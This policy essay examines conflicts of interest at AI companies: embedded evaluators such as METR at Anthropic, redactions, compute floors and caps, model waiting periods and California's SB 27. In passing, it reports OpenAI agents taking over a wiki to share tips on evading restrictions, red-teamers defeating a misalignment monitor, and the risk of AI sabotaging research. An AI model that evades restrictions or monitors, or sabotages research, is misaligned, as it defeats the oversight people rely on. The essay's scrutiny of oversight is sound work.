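Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some research methods secret. If a safety method also makes models much more capable, publishing it may help competitors, including those with weaker safeguards. Details of a monitoring system could help attackers evade it, and might help later models do the same if those details appear in their training data. A company that had to publish every useful discovery would also have less reason to pay for the research.

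These reasons apply much more to methods than to totals such as the safety share. A sudden change in the share might reveal a large training run, but the company could wait three months to publish the figure. A competitor is also unlikely to benefit from knowing how many results people checked or why the company abandoned projects, if the company describes the projects in general terms.

IFP considers the commercial and geopolitical concerns manageable. It argues that most leading companies in the US and China probably already understand the industry's general technical measures, and that the public interest in how each company automates its research outweighs the commercial sensitivity. It makes an exception for some details of new breakthroughs. IFP still opposes a legal duty to publish this information, and would limit legal publication duties to subjects such as risk management and incidents.

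Voluntary reporting leaves too much to the company. A company has most reason to withhold the figures most relevant to a conflict of interest when they look bad, and voluntary reporting lets it stop disclosing them then. The division of AI labour between safety and capability research is also part of a company's risk management, so it could reasonably fall under the duties IFP supports.

Regulators could receive sensitive details in confidence, as they already do with summaries of internal-use assessments. This would protect the company's methods, but the public would have to trust the regulator to read and understand the material. The EU code's drafters shared this worry and urged the EU to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff.

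The company decides what to redact and may benefit from the redactions. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment may have been justified, but outsiders can't judge that from the published version. The state laws require companies that redact their published safety documents to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and to keep the original for five years. An investigator who later suspects that a company used a trade secrecy claim to hide an embarrassing result would then have an original to compare with the published version.

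## Giving outside evaluators access to the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. The evaluator can examine the evidence while the company is still deciding, whereas a regulator who reads an unredacted report years later can only judge decisions already carried out. The evaluator can also ask for records the company never planned to publish.

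### Why published reports are not enough

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on every frontier AI company to give a team of outside evaluators this kind of access on a permanent basis. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long report can still be incomplete.

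OpenAI had recently shown what a company can leave out. Before the attack on Hugging Face, its agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to share tips on evading restrictions. OpenAI did not disclose the episode until outside researchers found it, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. An evaluator who could read the agents' logs could have learned of it without OpenAI's disclosure.

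Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), the team's six members use Anthropic's hardware and offices and can see nearly as much as the company's own risk-assessment staff. Nolan reports that evaluators may publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control.

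Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in or depend on the company they assess. Accenture fits this description poorly because it announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to large businesses.

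### What the White House Accord asks for

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord is voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by the board. The White House is considering whether to make them binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms more bluntly, as an instruction to companies to press ahead and "police yourselves".

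According to Anthropic, part of the pledge is a promise to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". A company could keep that promise by hiring an auditor to visit once a year and review its procedures. Under the pledge, OpenAI and Google have agreed to some outside checking, but neither appears to have promised permanent access like METR's at Anthropic.

OpenAI has given outsiders access for particular jobs, including the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. For another job, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents for misalignment, and found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). An evaluator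 based permanently at the company could test the patches. METR ran a similar exercise at Anthropic in March, but its list of publications includes none at Google.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's most detailed work at Anthropic began before the October arrangement and ended two weeks after it. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This was roughly half a year's work for one person.

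The outside evaluators interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark results for released and unreleased models, along with figures on training compute, staff numbers and AI usage. They also saw employee surveys but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose after October 2025 with how quickly they had risen since March 2024. For each estimate, the table shows how long a year of Anthropic's progress at the new pace would have taken at the old pace.

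| Estimate | Pace compared with the old one | Months of old progress in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times | 23 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 18 to 34 |
| Other reasonable ways to do the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 times | 17 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising | About 24, but possibly 16 or 36 |

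METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR called this estimate substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described "signs of life". Lorica adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year.

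These results come from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models already score so high on many benchmarks that further improvement is hard to measure. Many problems in alignment research can't be scored this way. The assessment is good evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster, but it doesn't show that safety research is keeping up.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's consent. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and said it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on them. METR listed the subjects it could not discuss, such as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

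Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, but it could justify withholding almost any useful detail about how AI speeds up research. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent team might have reached a different estimate from the same records. The public has only METR's interpretation. Anthropic had no editorial control over METR's verdict but still controlled most of the evidence for it.

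### The check that Anthropic dropped

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capability and safety research. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic doesn't appear to have given a public reason. The reason may be innocent, since the company doesn't plan its compute by individual workload and may have struggled to produce reliable figures. Either way, METR did not verify Anthropic's estimate that safety gets about 6 per cent of research compute.

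This omission matters more than the redactions for anyone judging how Anthropic uses its AI researchers. Evaluators have seen the evidence a company redacts and can take it into account, but they have no answer to publish if the company removes the question. METR established that Anthropic's models were improving faster and gave an informed estimate of how much AI contributed. Its published findings don't show how much AI labour went to safety, whether that share had fallen, or whether safety teams had the same models as everyone else.

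Most of those questions require less scientific judgement than the one METR answered. An evaluator could answer them approximately with the company's records of who ran which jobs and a set of written rules for labelling the work. The obstacle at Anthropic was that the company could change the scope of the assessment after it had started.

### What the August risk report left out

METR's access was more useful for checking claims that Anthropic had already made. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the unredacted version was less certain. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

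METR calculated the figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. It suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than the public wording, "less than two". That wording was consistent with 1.97, but a reader could easily have thought the company was well short of the threshold in its safety policy. Only someone who had seen both versions could discover the difference.

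Despite the criticism, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. Anthropic does not appear to have answered the complaint about its wording directly, but five days after METR published the review, the company disclosed that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

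METR had found more serious faults in the previous risk report, from February. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of its staff, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In May, METR (2026) replied that the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and their framing could affect the answers. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also reviewed the changes Anthropic planned to make in response.

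A reader of the February report could not have found the miscounted answer. The error probably made little difference by itself, but it favoured the conclusion Anthropic was arguing for.

### What the evaluators depend on

Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator that loses access can't do its work, so it has a reason to be careful about which disagreements it makes public.

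Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't send its supervisors away, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

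METR accepted no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Gyges considers this a form of payment, since model use is what the company sells. The free use also creates a practical dependence, because evaluators now need AI to get through the many records that AI agents produce. However, METR has other funding, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

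Some of METR's funding is indirectly connected to Anthropic. Gyges traces $10 million of it to a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient Giving's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits that this can't be proved. Such a long chain is weak evidence that anyone influenced METR's conclusions, but it does show how few people with money and expertise in this field have no connection to the companies.

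Evaluators may also want to work for the companies they assess. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the same conflict of interest review that person's work. These precautions were sensible but only work if evaluators tell their employer about such talks.

Gyges goes too far in dismissing METR as a check. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have criticised two of its risk reports or revealed that the company had dropped a planned check. The objection is stronger when it concerns METR's lack of power, since METR could tell the public that Anthropic had left a question unanswered but could not make the company answer it.

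Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack but wrote in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outsiders would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but they could form their own view of difficult scientific judgements. Companies would also find it harder to get away with hiring "overly-friendly evaluators". METR's November assessment fell well short of this standard because of Anthropic's redactions.

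### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that auditors' terms of employment affect what they report comes from environmental inspections in India. The state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues tested a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

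They left about half the plants under the old rules, chosen at random. For the others, they made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

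Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the limit.

The new system made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the terms of the job mattered more than the auditor's character. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

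The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed, so a regulator who copied only the random assignment might get a weaker result. Pollution is also easier to measure than AI safety. A second inspector can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of an AI system, and that companies' safety claims are often too imprecise to verify. Two honest evaluators may therefore disagree about whether a model is safe.

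The lesson from Gujarat applies best to facts that a second person can check, such as which teams used which chips, whether the monitoring was on, and how many AI researchers worked on a project. These facts are also the most relevant to whether a company is neglecting safety research.

### Terms a regulator could write

A regulator could license a pool of evaluators and assign them to companies at random. A company could object only for a reason listed in the rules, such as an evaluator's ties to a competitor. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed a rating and assignment system to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick the most lenient assessor. Illinois, by contrast, will let companies choose and pay their own auditors.

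Random assignment achieves little if only one organisation can do the work. Until more can, the regulator could license individuals, form mixed teams from non-profits, universities and government institutes, and move them to another company every two years. It could also bar evaluators from accepting a job at a company for a year after assessing it. A longer ban would protect independence better but would discourage some of the few people with the right skills from becoming evaluators, because AI companies are among their most likely employers.

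The companies could pay for the system through a levy, with a central fund setting the evaluators' fees. Twenty evaluators at a company, at $500,000 each, would cost $10 million a year. Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure about every four hours in the second quarter of 2026. The fund should also buy the AI usage that evaluators need, so that they don't have to ask the company for free access.

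The rules on scope should prevent a company from withdrawing a question once an assessment has begun. In November, Amodei proposed a law that would require all frontier companies to admit embedded evaluators, who would assess whether the companies' safety practices and risk controls are adequate. Lifland supports the proposal. But a company could interpret "safety practices" to include its safeguards but not how it divides its research. The law should therefore explicitly cover the share of compute and AI labour that goes to safety, the models each team can use, and the reasons for ending safety projects. Evaluators would need the underlying job records, because the company could choose what to include in a summary.

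Evaluators should be free to publish any conclusion they reach, their confidence in it, and a list of the questions they could not answer. The company could ask for redactions to protect security or research methods, but the regulator should decide whether to allow them. Each redaction could expire after a year unless the company shows that the information is still sensitive. The regulator should receive the complete report, and the company should not be allowed to redact totals such as its safety share.

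Companies reasonably worry that evaluators could leak their secrets. METR had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the company's own machines, as METR's team does at Anthropic, and the regulator could set security standards as a condition of the licence.

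Finally, evaluators should check the work labelled as safety research at times the company can't predict. A company that knew the date could give its AI researchers safety tasks for the week of the inspection and then return them to capability work. Suppose it takes them off safety work for 4 of the 13 weeks in each quarter. An evaluator who examines one randomly chosen week per quarter has a 31 per cent chance of picking one of those weeks in any quarter, and a 77 per cent chance of picking at least one over a year (1 − (9 ÷ 13)^4). With two random weeks per quarter, the yearly chance rises to 95 per cent.

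The evaluator could choose which weeks to sample after the quarter ends and work from stored records, as long as the company can't alter them. A second evaluator from another organisation should then relabel a fifth of the sampled jobs without seeing the first evaluator's labels. If the two often disagree, the regulator would know that the labelling rules need work or that one evaluator has been too generous to the company.

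## Rules that would keep AI researchers on safety work

An evaluator with reliable labels can report that a company has moved its AI researchers off safety work, but no current law would make the company move them back. Several proposed rules could do so by controlling when a company may use a new model for capability research, how it divides its compute, or who manages the safety research.

| Rule | How it could help safety research | Main cost | What an evaluator must check | An easy way round it |
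|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period for new models | Safety researchers get each model first | Capability research uses an older model | Who used the new model, and for what | Use a smaller model that the rule doesn't cover |
| Minimum share for published safety research | Reserves compute for it | Less compute for other uses, and fewer secrets | Whether the company published the work | Fill the quota with work of little value |
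| Maximum share for capability research | Frees compute that safety could use | Slower progress in capability | All of the company's compute | Have another company do the research |
| Separate safety organisation | Its managers have no next model to build | Less contact with the people who train the models | Who controls its money, compute and access | Give it new models late |

### Waiting periods

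A waiting period bars a company from using a new model for capability research until a set time after training. Anthropic announced one in November 2026. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security work, as Parekh notes, although it must first judge the model safe for internal use. If those checks took ten days, safety researchers would get a head start of only four days.

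Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment and may lengthen the waiting period, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic to impose waiting period on AI self-improvement* (2026). Amodei argues that even a short wait keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. He proposes a legally required waiting period for the whole industry, initially 60 to 90 days, that a government agency could extend substantially.

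The effect of a 14-day wait depends on how often a company finishes new models. If it finishes a frontier model every 60 days, a 14-day wait keeps the newest one out of capability research 23 per cent of the time (14 ÷ 60). A 60-day wait does so all the time, because the next model arrives on the day the wait ends.

| Time between new models | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
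| 30 days | 47 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 60 days | 23 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 120 days | 12 per cent | 50 per cent | 75 per cent |

The 60-day interval is an assumption, but Anthropic's recent releases make it plausible. Rojas lists Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. But Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller models, so that release may not have advanced the frontier. A company may also finish training a model well before releasing it.

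The AI Futures Project has modelled how much each period would slow AI development. Lifland reports that a 14-day wait, if companies kept to it throughout the coming acceleration, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. The estimates for the longer period are very uncertain and rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

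The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic loses control of its AI, the waits add up to 84 days. Even that total overstates the delay, because he assumes that all progress stops during each wait, whereas in practice capability researchers would carry on with the previous model.

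A simple equation shows what the wait costs the company. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45,

where labour includes both people and AI. Suppose a new model would raise a company's research labour by 20 per cent. Without that model, research runs at about 90 per cent of the pace it could have reached, so waiting 14 days in every 60 costs about eight days of progress a year. If the new model would quadruple research labour, the same wait costs about 45 days. A waiting period is therefore cheap while each model is only slightly better than the last, and becomes expensive when AI research speeds up sharply. Lifland and colleagues point out that people who doubt such a speed-up have little reason to oppose the rule, since they should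 expect it to have little effect.

They suggested a much stricter version in August, under which companies could do AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. If a company produced a new model every 60 days, its researchers would be four or five models behind. The rule would delay when an AI system could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. The public would also probably get each model before the company used it to build the next one.

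Lifland and colleagues would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research from the waiting period for a new model, but they would drop the exemptions if these made the rule too complicated or too easy to abuse. A waiting period with no exemptions slows safety and capabilities research alike, so it gives safety no advantage. If safety research is exempt, an evaluator has to decide whether each use of the new model qualifies. That is easier than labelling all the company's work, because the evaluator has to examine the use of only one model for a limited time.

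The evaluator also needs a complete record of the company's compute. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that without one, a company could break almost any such rule on chips that nobody monitors. Even a company that complied fully could give safety researchers access to the model but too little compute to do much with it.

### Minimum shares of compute

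Lifland and colleagues also proposed two floors, or minimum shares of compute, to address this problem. A company would have to use about 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for capability research. They credit Hubinger, of Anthropic, with inspiring the safety floor. They are confident that strict limits would be worthwhile by the time companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI, a point they expect companies to reach between 2027 and 2030. They recommend trying a safety floor of 5 to 20 per cent before then.

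The customer floor lets companies keep earning money from existing models. A company would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside, because it could otherwise use its customers to help with capability research.

Requiring the company to publish its work is meant to spare auditors from having to separate safety research from capability research. They would check only that the work had been published. If the company used compute set aside for safety research to improve its models, it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. For example, a training method that costs $100 million to discover might earn the company $150 million if nobody else had it, but far less once rivals could copy it, so the company would no longer have a financial reason to fund the research.

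By default, the company would publish the results of every job and all the code, with some exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Safety researchers could ask the auditors to approve further redactions, but the company would still have to publish any capability progress.

Having to publish the research can make it less useful. A company won't want to use its best code and algorithms in experiments it has to publish, so its AI researchers may end up studying older or simpler systems, and their findings may not apply to the model the company is about to release. Any safety research too sensitive to publish, such as work on the weaknesses of a monitoring system, would have to come out of the remaining 5 per cent, along with capability research.

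Lifland and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a safety floor of about 5 per cent, which would do little harm even if companies effectively spent it all on capability. The regulator could adjust the exceptions until the research was useful, then raise the floor towards 25 per cent. A company could still meet the floor with large, uninformative experiments, but outside researchers would see the results and could complain.

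In November, Larsen and Dean proposed a cap on capability research instead. They roughly estimate that capping it at 15 per cent of compute from January 2027 would delay very rapid AI self-improvement by a year. They count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, including safety research that does so, so a company can't avoid the cap by giving a mixed project a safety purpose.

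The cap doesn't determine what happens to the compute it frees. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, capability research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of compute, and most of the difference goes to customers. Research with little capability benefit rises from 4 to 11 per cent, but the cap doesn't require even that increase, so a company could comply without putting any more AI researchers on safety.

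Limits this tight also require accurate measurement. Larsen and Dean think thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, a company allowed to use 5 per cent for capability research could secretly use more than twice its limit. If the limit were 15 per cent, the company could go over by 40 per cent.

Amodei is open to limits on compute, but he would prefer that the government block a company from training or deploying a more capable model until it has developed matching safeguards (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Safety work would then be the quickest route to the next model, so a company might put more AI researchers on it even without a quota. But Lifland and colleagues warn that companies would pressure whoever decides whether the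 safeguards are good enough. They also doubt that rules based on near-term risk would do enough to support research on later systems, which companies already have the least reason to fund.

### How much to require and who pays

Extra compute for safety has to be taken from serving customers or from capability research. Gan compares these two sources in an economic model of the period between fully automated coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. This period lasts 18 months if development runs at full speed. The company in the model starts with 50 per cent of its compute on capability research, 5 per cent on safety and 45 per cent on serving customers.

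The pace of capability progress is

φ × √(x × K),

where x is the share of compute used for capability research, K is the company's total compute, and φ is the productivity of the AI doing the research. Total compute doubles every six months, and φ rises tenfold over the period. Halving x adds only about four months to the 18, because the slower company reaches the later stages when it has more compute.

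Doubling safety's share of compute from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up the company's learning about safety by about a fifth, because only half of its usual learning depends on dedicated compute and that half grows with the square root of the compute. A regulator gets more protection from safety compute used early in the period, because what the company learns lowers the risk in every later month.

If the compute for safety research is taken from customers, capability research stays on schedule and customers get less service. If it is taken from capability research, safety researchers also get more time before each new level of capability. In Gan's main comparison, a unit of safety compute taken from capability research cuts the modelled risk by 25 per cent more than a unit taken from customers. However, customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes free when capability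 research ends.

The better choice depends on how much of that compute customers could use. If they would receive more than 63.5 per cent of all compute after capability research ends, delay is expensive and customers are the cheaper source. Below that threshold, capability research should pay too. In Gan's two main cases, customers end up with 95 per cent because they can use everything that becomes free, or stay at 45 per cent because they can use none of it. For each unit of service that customers lose, the company reduces cumulative risk by:

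- 0.084 if the compute comes from customers
- 0.062 if it comes from capability research and customers could use all the freed compute
- 0.111 if it comes from capability research and customers could use none of it

Capability research is also the cheaper source of compute if it starts with more than 64 per cent of the total, even when customers could use everything it frees. Gan thinks this applies to Anthropic because at least 73 per cent of its compute spending doesn't go to serving paying customers. But capability research is only part of that share and may well be below 64 per cent of the total.

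Gan then lets the regulator take 11.5 per cent of the value of customers' service during the 18 months, equal to about two months of average service. If the shares of compute stay constant, this is enough to raise safety's share from 5 to about 15 per cent. If more of the safety compute is used early in the period, the modelled probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent. A starting probability of 25 per cent falls to 14 per cent. The model adds up risk over time as a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). H falls by almost half in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first.

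These risks are assumed rather than estimated from data. Gan set the productivity of safety research by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk to 40 per cent. If safety research is less productive than that, the same compute would reduce the risk by less. Gan also assumed that the regulator can see how the company uses its compute and enforce the division, and that the company has no aims of its own. The model therefore leaves out the conflict of interest, and its results show what a rule could achieve if companies couldn't evade it.

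Gan's equation can also give a rough idea of how far the AI Futures Project's floors would go. The table applies constant shares throughout.

| Division of compute | Customers | Capability research | Safety research | Safety share of research compute | Months to the end of the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's starting division | 45 per cent | 50 per cent | 5 per cent | 9 per cent | 18 |
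| Customers pay for more safety | 35 per cent | 50 per cent | 15 per cent | 23 per cent | 18 |
| Capability research pays | 45 per cent | 40 per cent | 15 per cent | 27 per cent | 19 |
| AI Futures Project's floors | 70 per cent | 5 per cent | 25 per cent | 83 per cent | 33 |

If spillover from safety research is worth another 5 per cent of compute for capability, as Lifland and colleagues assume, the last figure falls from 33 months to 28. That brings the delay caused by the floors within the 12 months that Gan allows, based on how long a rival might need to catch up.

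Gan also mentions a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. That is more than the 23 or 27 per cent in the middle rows, but much less than the floors would require. A regulator could reasonably begin with a floor of 10 to 15 per cent of all compute. Gan finds that it does little harm to fix the shares before anyone knows how productive safety research will be, unless that research also advances capability. The regulator could raise the floor as it learned how large the spillover was.

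### A bill that combines two rules

California may be the first to try some of these ideas. On 8 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. From April 2027, the bill would cap the share of compute that the largest developers could use for frontier AI research and make them wait before using a new model for that research. It doesn't yet specify the cap or the length of the wait. From July 2027, a state agency could also set a minimum share of compute for safety.

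elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, explain why a legislature might want both rules. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more lasting benefits. They rate the cap as equally good or slightly better, but think it best to combine the two. Tadepalli's analysis also supports a cap. Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below half, well under METR's best guess, because the company would also have expanded its research compute to make use of the extra labour.

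The members of the AI Futures Project who wrote Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, but they found several ways round it:

- Both rules cover only models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. A new model just below that size may already outperform the older, larger models that a waiting period of several months would allow.
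- A start-up could do research with a large developer's newest model, without a wait and without using up the developer's allowance, and the results could find their way back.
- Each developer chooses how to count its computing operations, and can pick the method that makes its research share look smallest.
- Independent checks of the compute figures start only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then the regulator has no power to audit them.

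The first problem is the most serious, because a company could evade the waiting period without breaking the law. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. The legislature could address the second problem by counting any research that a developer buys or receives from others towards its own allowance. The bill's maximum fine is $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, per violation per day. This maximum could be far higher than the one under California's existing law, but the bill leaves the percentage blank.

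### Moving safety research out of the company

All these rules leave the safety research under managers who also want the next model. Another approach is to give models and compute to outside researchers. The AI Futures Project's safety floor would already allow this, since a company could meet it by donating compute to AI safety non-profits. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the second quarter of 2026, 5 per cent of its compute and infrastructure budget would be about $1.1 billion a year.

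A more ambitious version is a permanent organisation that does safety research and has no capability team. It could run thousands of AI researchers, and nobody there could reassign them to the next product. The company would have to give up control of the compute as well as the staff. A company that could still interrupt the organisation's jobs or decide which models it may use would keep most of its present influence.

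Wall Street offers a precedent for such rules. In the 1990s, stock analysts at investment banks advised the public on which shares to buy, while their colleagues earned fees from the companies the analysts rated. Some analysts recommended shares they privately disparaged. In April 2003, ten large firms reached a settlement with US regulators, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and New York's attorney general. The firms paid about $1.4 billion in total and agreed to separate their analysts from their bankers. Bankers could no longer influence analysts' pay or decide which companies the analysts covered, and analysts could no longer help win banking business. The firms also had to give customers research from independent companies for five years, at a cost of more than $400 million.

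The separation reduced the bias but did not make the research better overall. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira, Wang and Zach, 2009) studied the settlement together with related rules from the same period. After these changes, a bank's business with a company no longer made the bank's analysts more likely to recommend the company's shares. But those analysts were still reluctant to issue negative recommendations, and recommendations overall became less informative.

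In *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (2017), Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller compared banks that had signed the settlement with banks that hadn't. Affiliation bias fell substantially at the banks that had signed but continued at the others, which were bound only by the general industry rules. This suggests that an AI company's voluntary separation, or a loosely worded rule, would achieve much less than detailed terms that a regulator can enforce.

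The comparison has limits. An analyst can do much of the job with public information, while a safety researcher needs the model itself, so an AI company could weaken a separate organisation by giving it access late. Investors could also check an analyst's recommendations against later share prices, whereas an error in alignment research may stay hidden until a dangerous model is in use.

Separation could also make safety researchers less expert. People who work beside the teams that train a model learn about its quirks and failed experiments before anyone writes them down. Alignment also depends partly on how a company trains its models, and an outside organisation can't do that training. These are good reasons to keep some alignment staff inside the company. They apply less to safety tests and to research on later systems, which need access to models more than daily contact with product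 teams. The outside organisation could also borrow company engineers for a year at a time, and someone with no stake in the next release could set their pay in advance.

### Competition and China

Amodei recommends that everyone wait 60 to 90 days but has adopted a 14-day wait at Anthropic. BNN Bloomberg links the difference to pressure from investors and the need to keep up with rivals. Häggström thinks competition is no excuse, because a company that might be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay. A law requiring a wait would make their disagreement less important, because every American competitor would have to wait too.

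Even a law that applies to all companies affects them differently. A company with many customers could easily use 70 per cent of its compute to serve them, but a newer one might have to leave chips idle. The regulator could avoid this by letting a company count compute that it rents to others or donates to safety research. A waiting period affects companies more evenly, although the burden is greatest for those that rely most on AI to do their research.

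American law can't slow down Chinese companies directly. In August, Lifland and colleagues put the American lead at about four to eight months. They estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and algorithms. American companies are also poorly protected against theft by foreign governments, so a company that develops AI quickly may soon lose its most capable model to China. Lifland and colleagues think that slower development with better security could increase the American lead.

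Parrack (2026) writes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI takes over research, this also becomes an advantage in labour, because compute determines how many AI researchers a country can run. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also thinks the American advantage leaves room for reasonable precautions.

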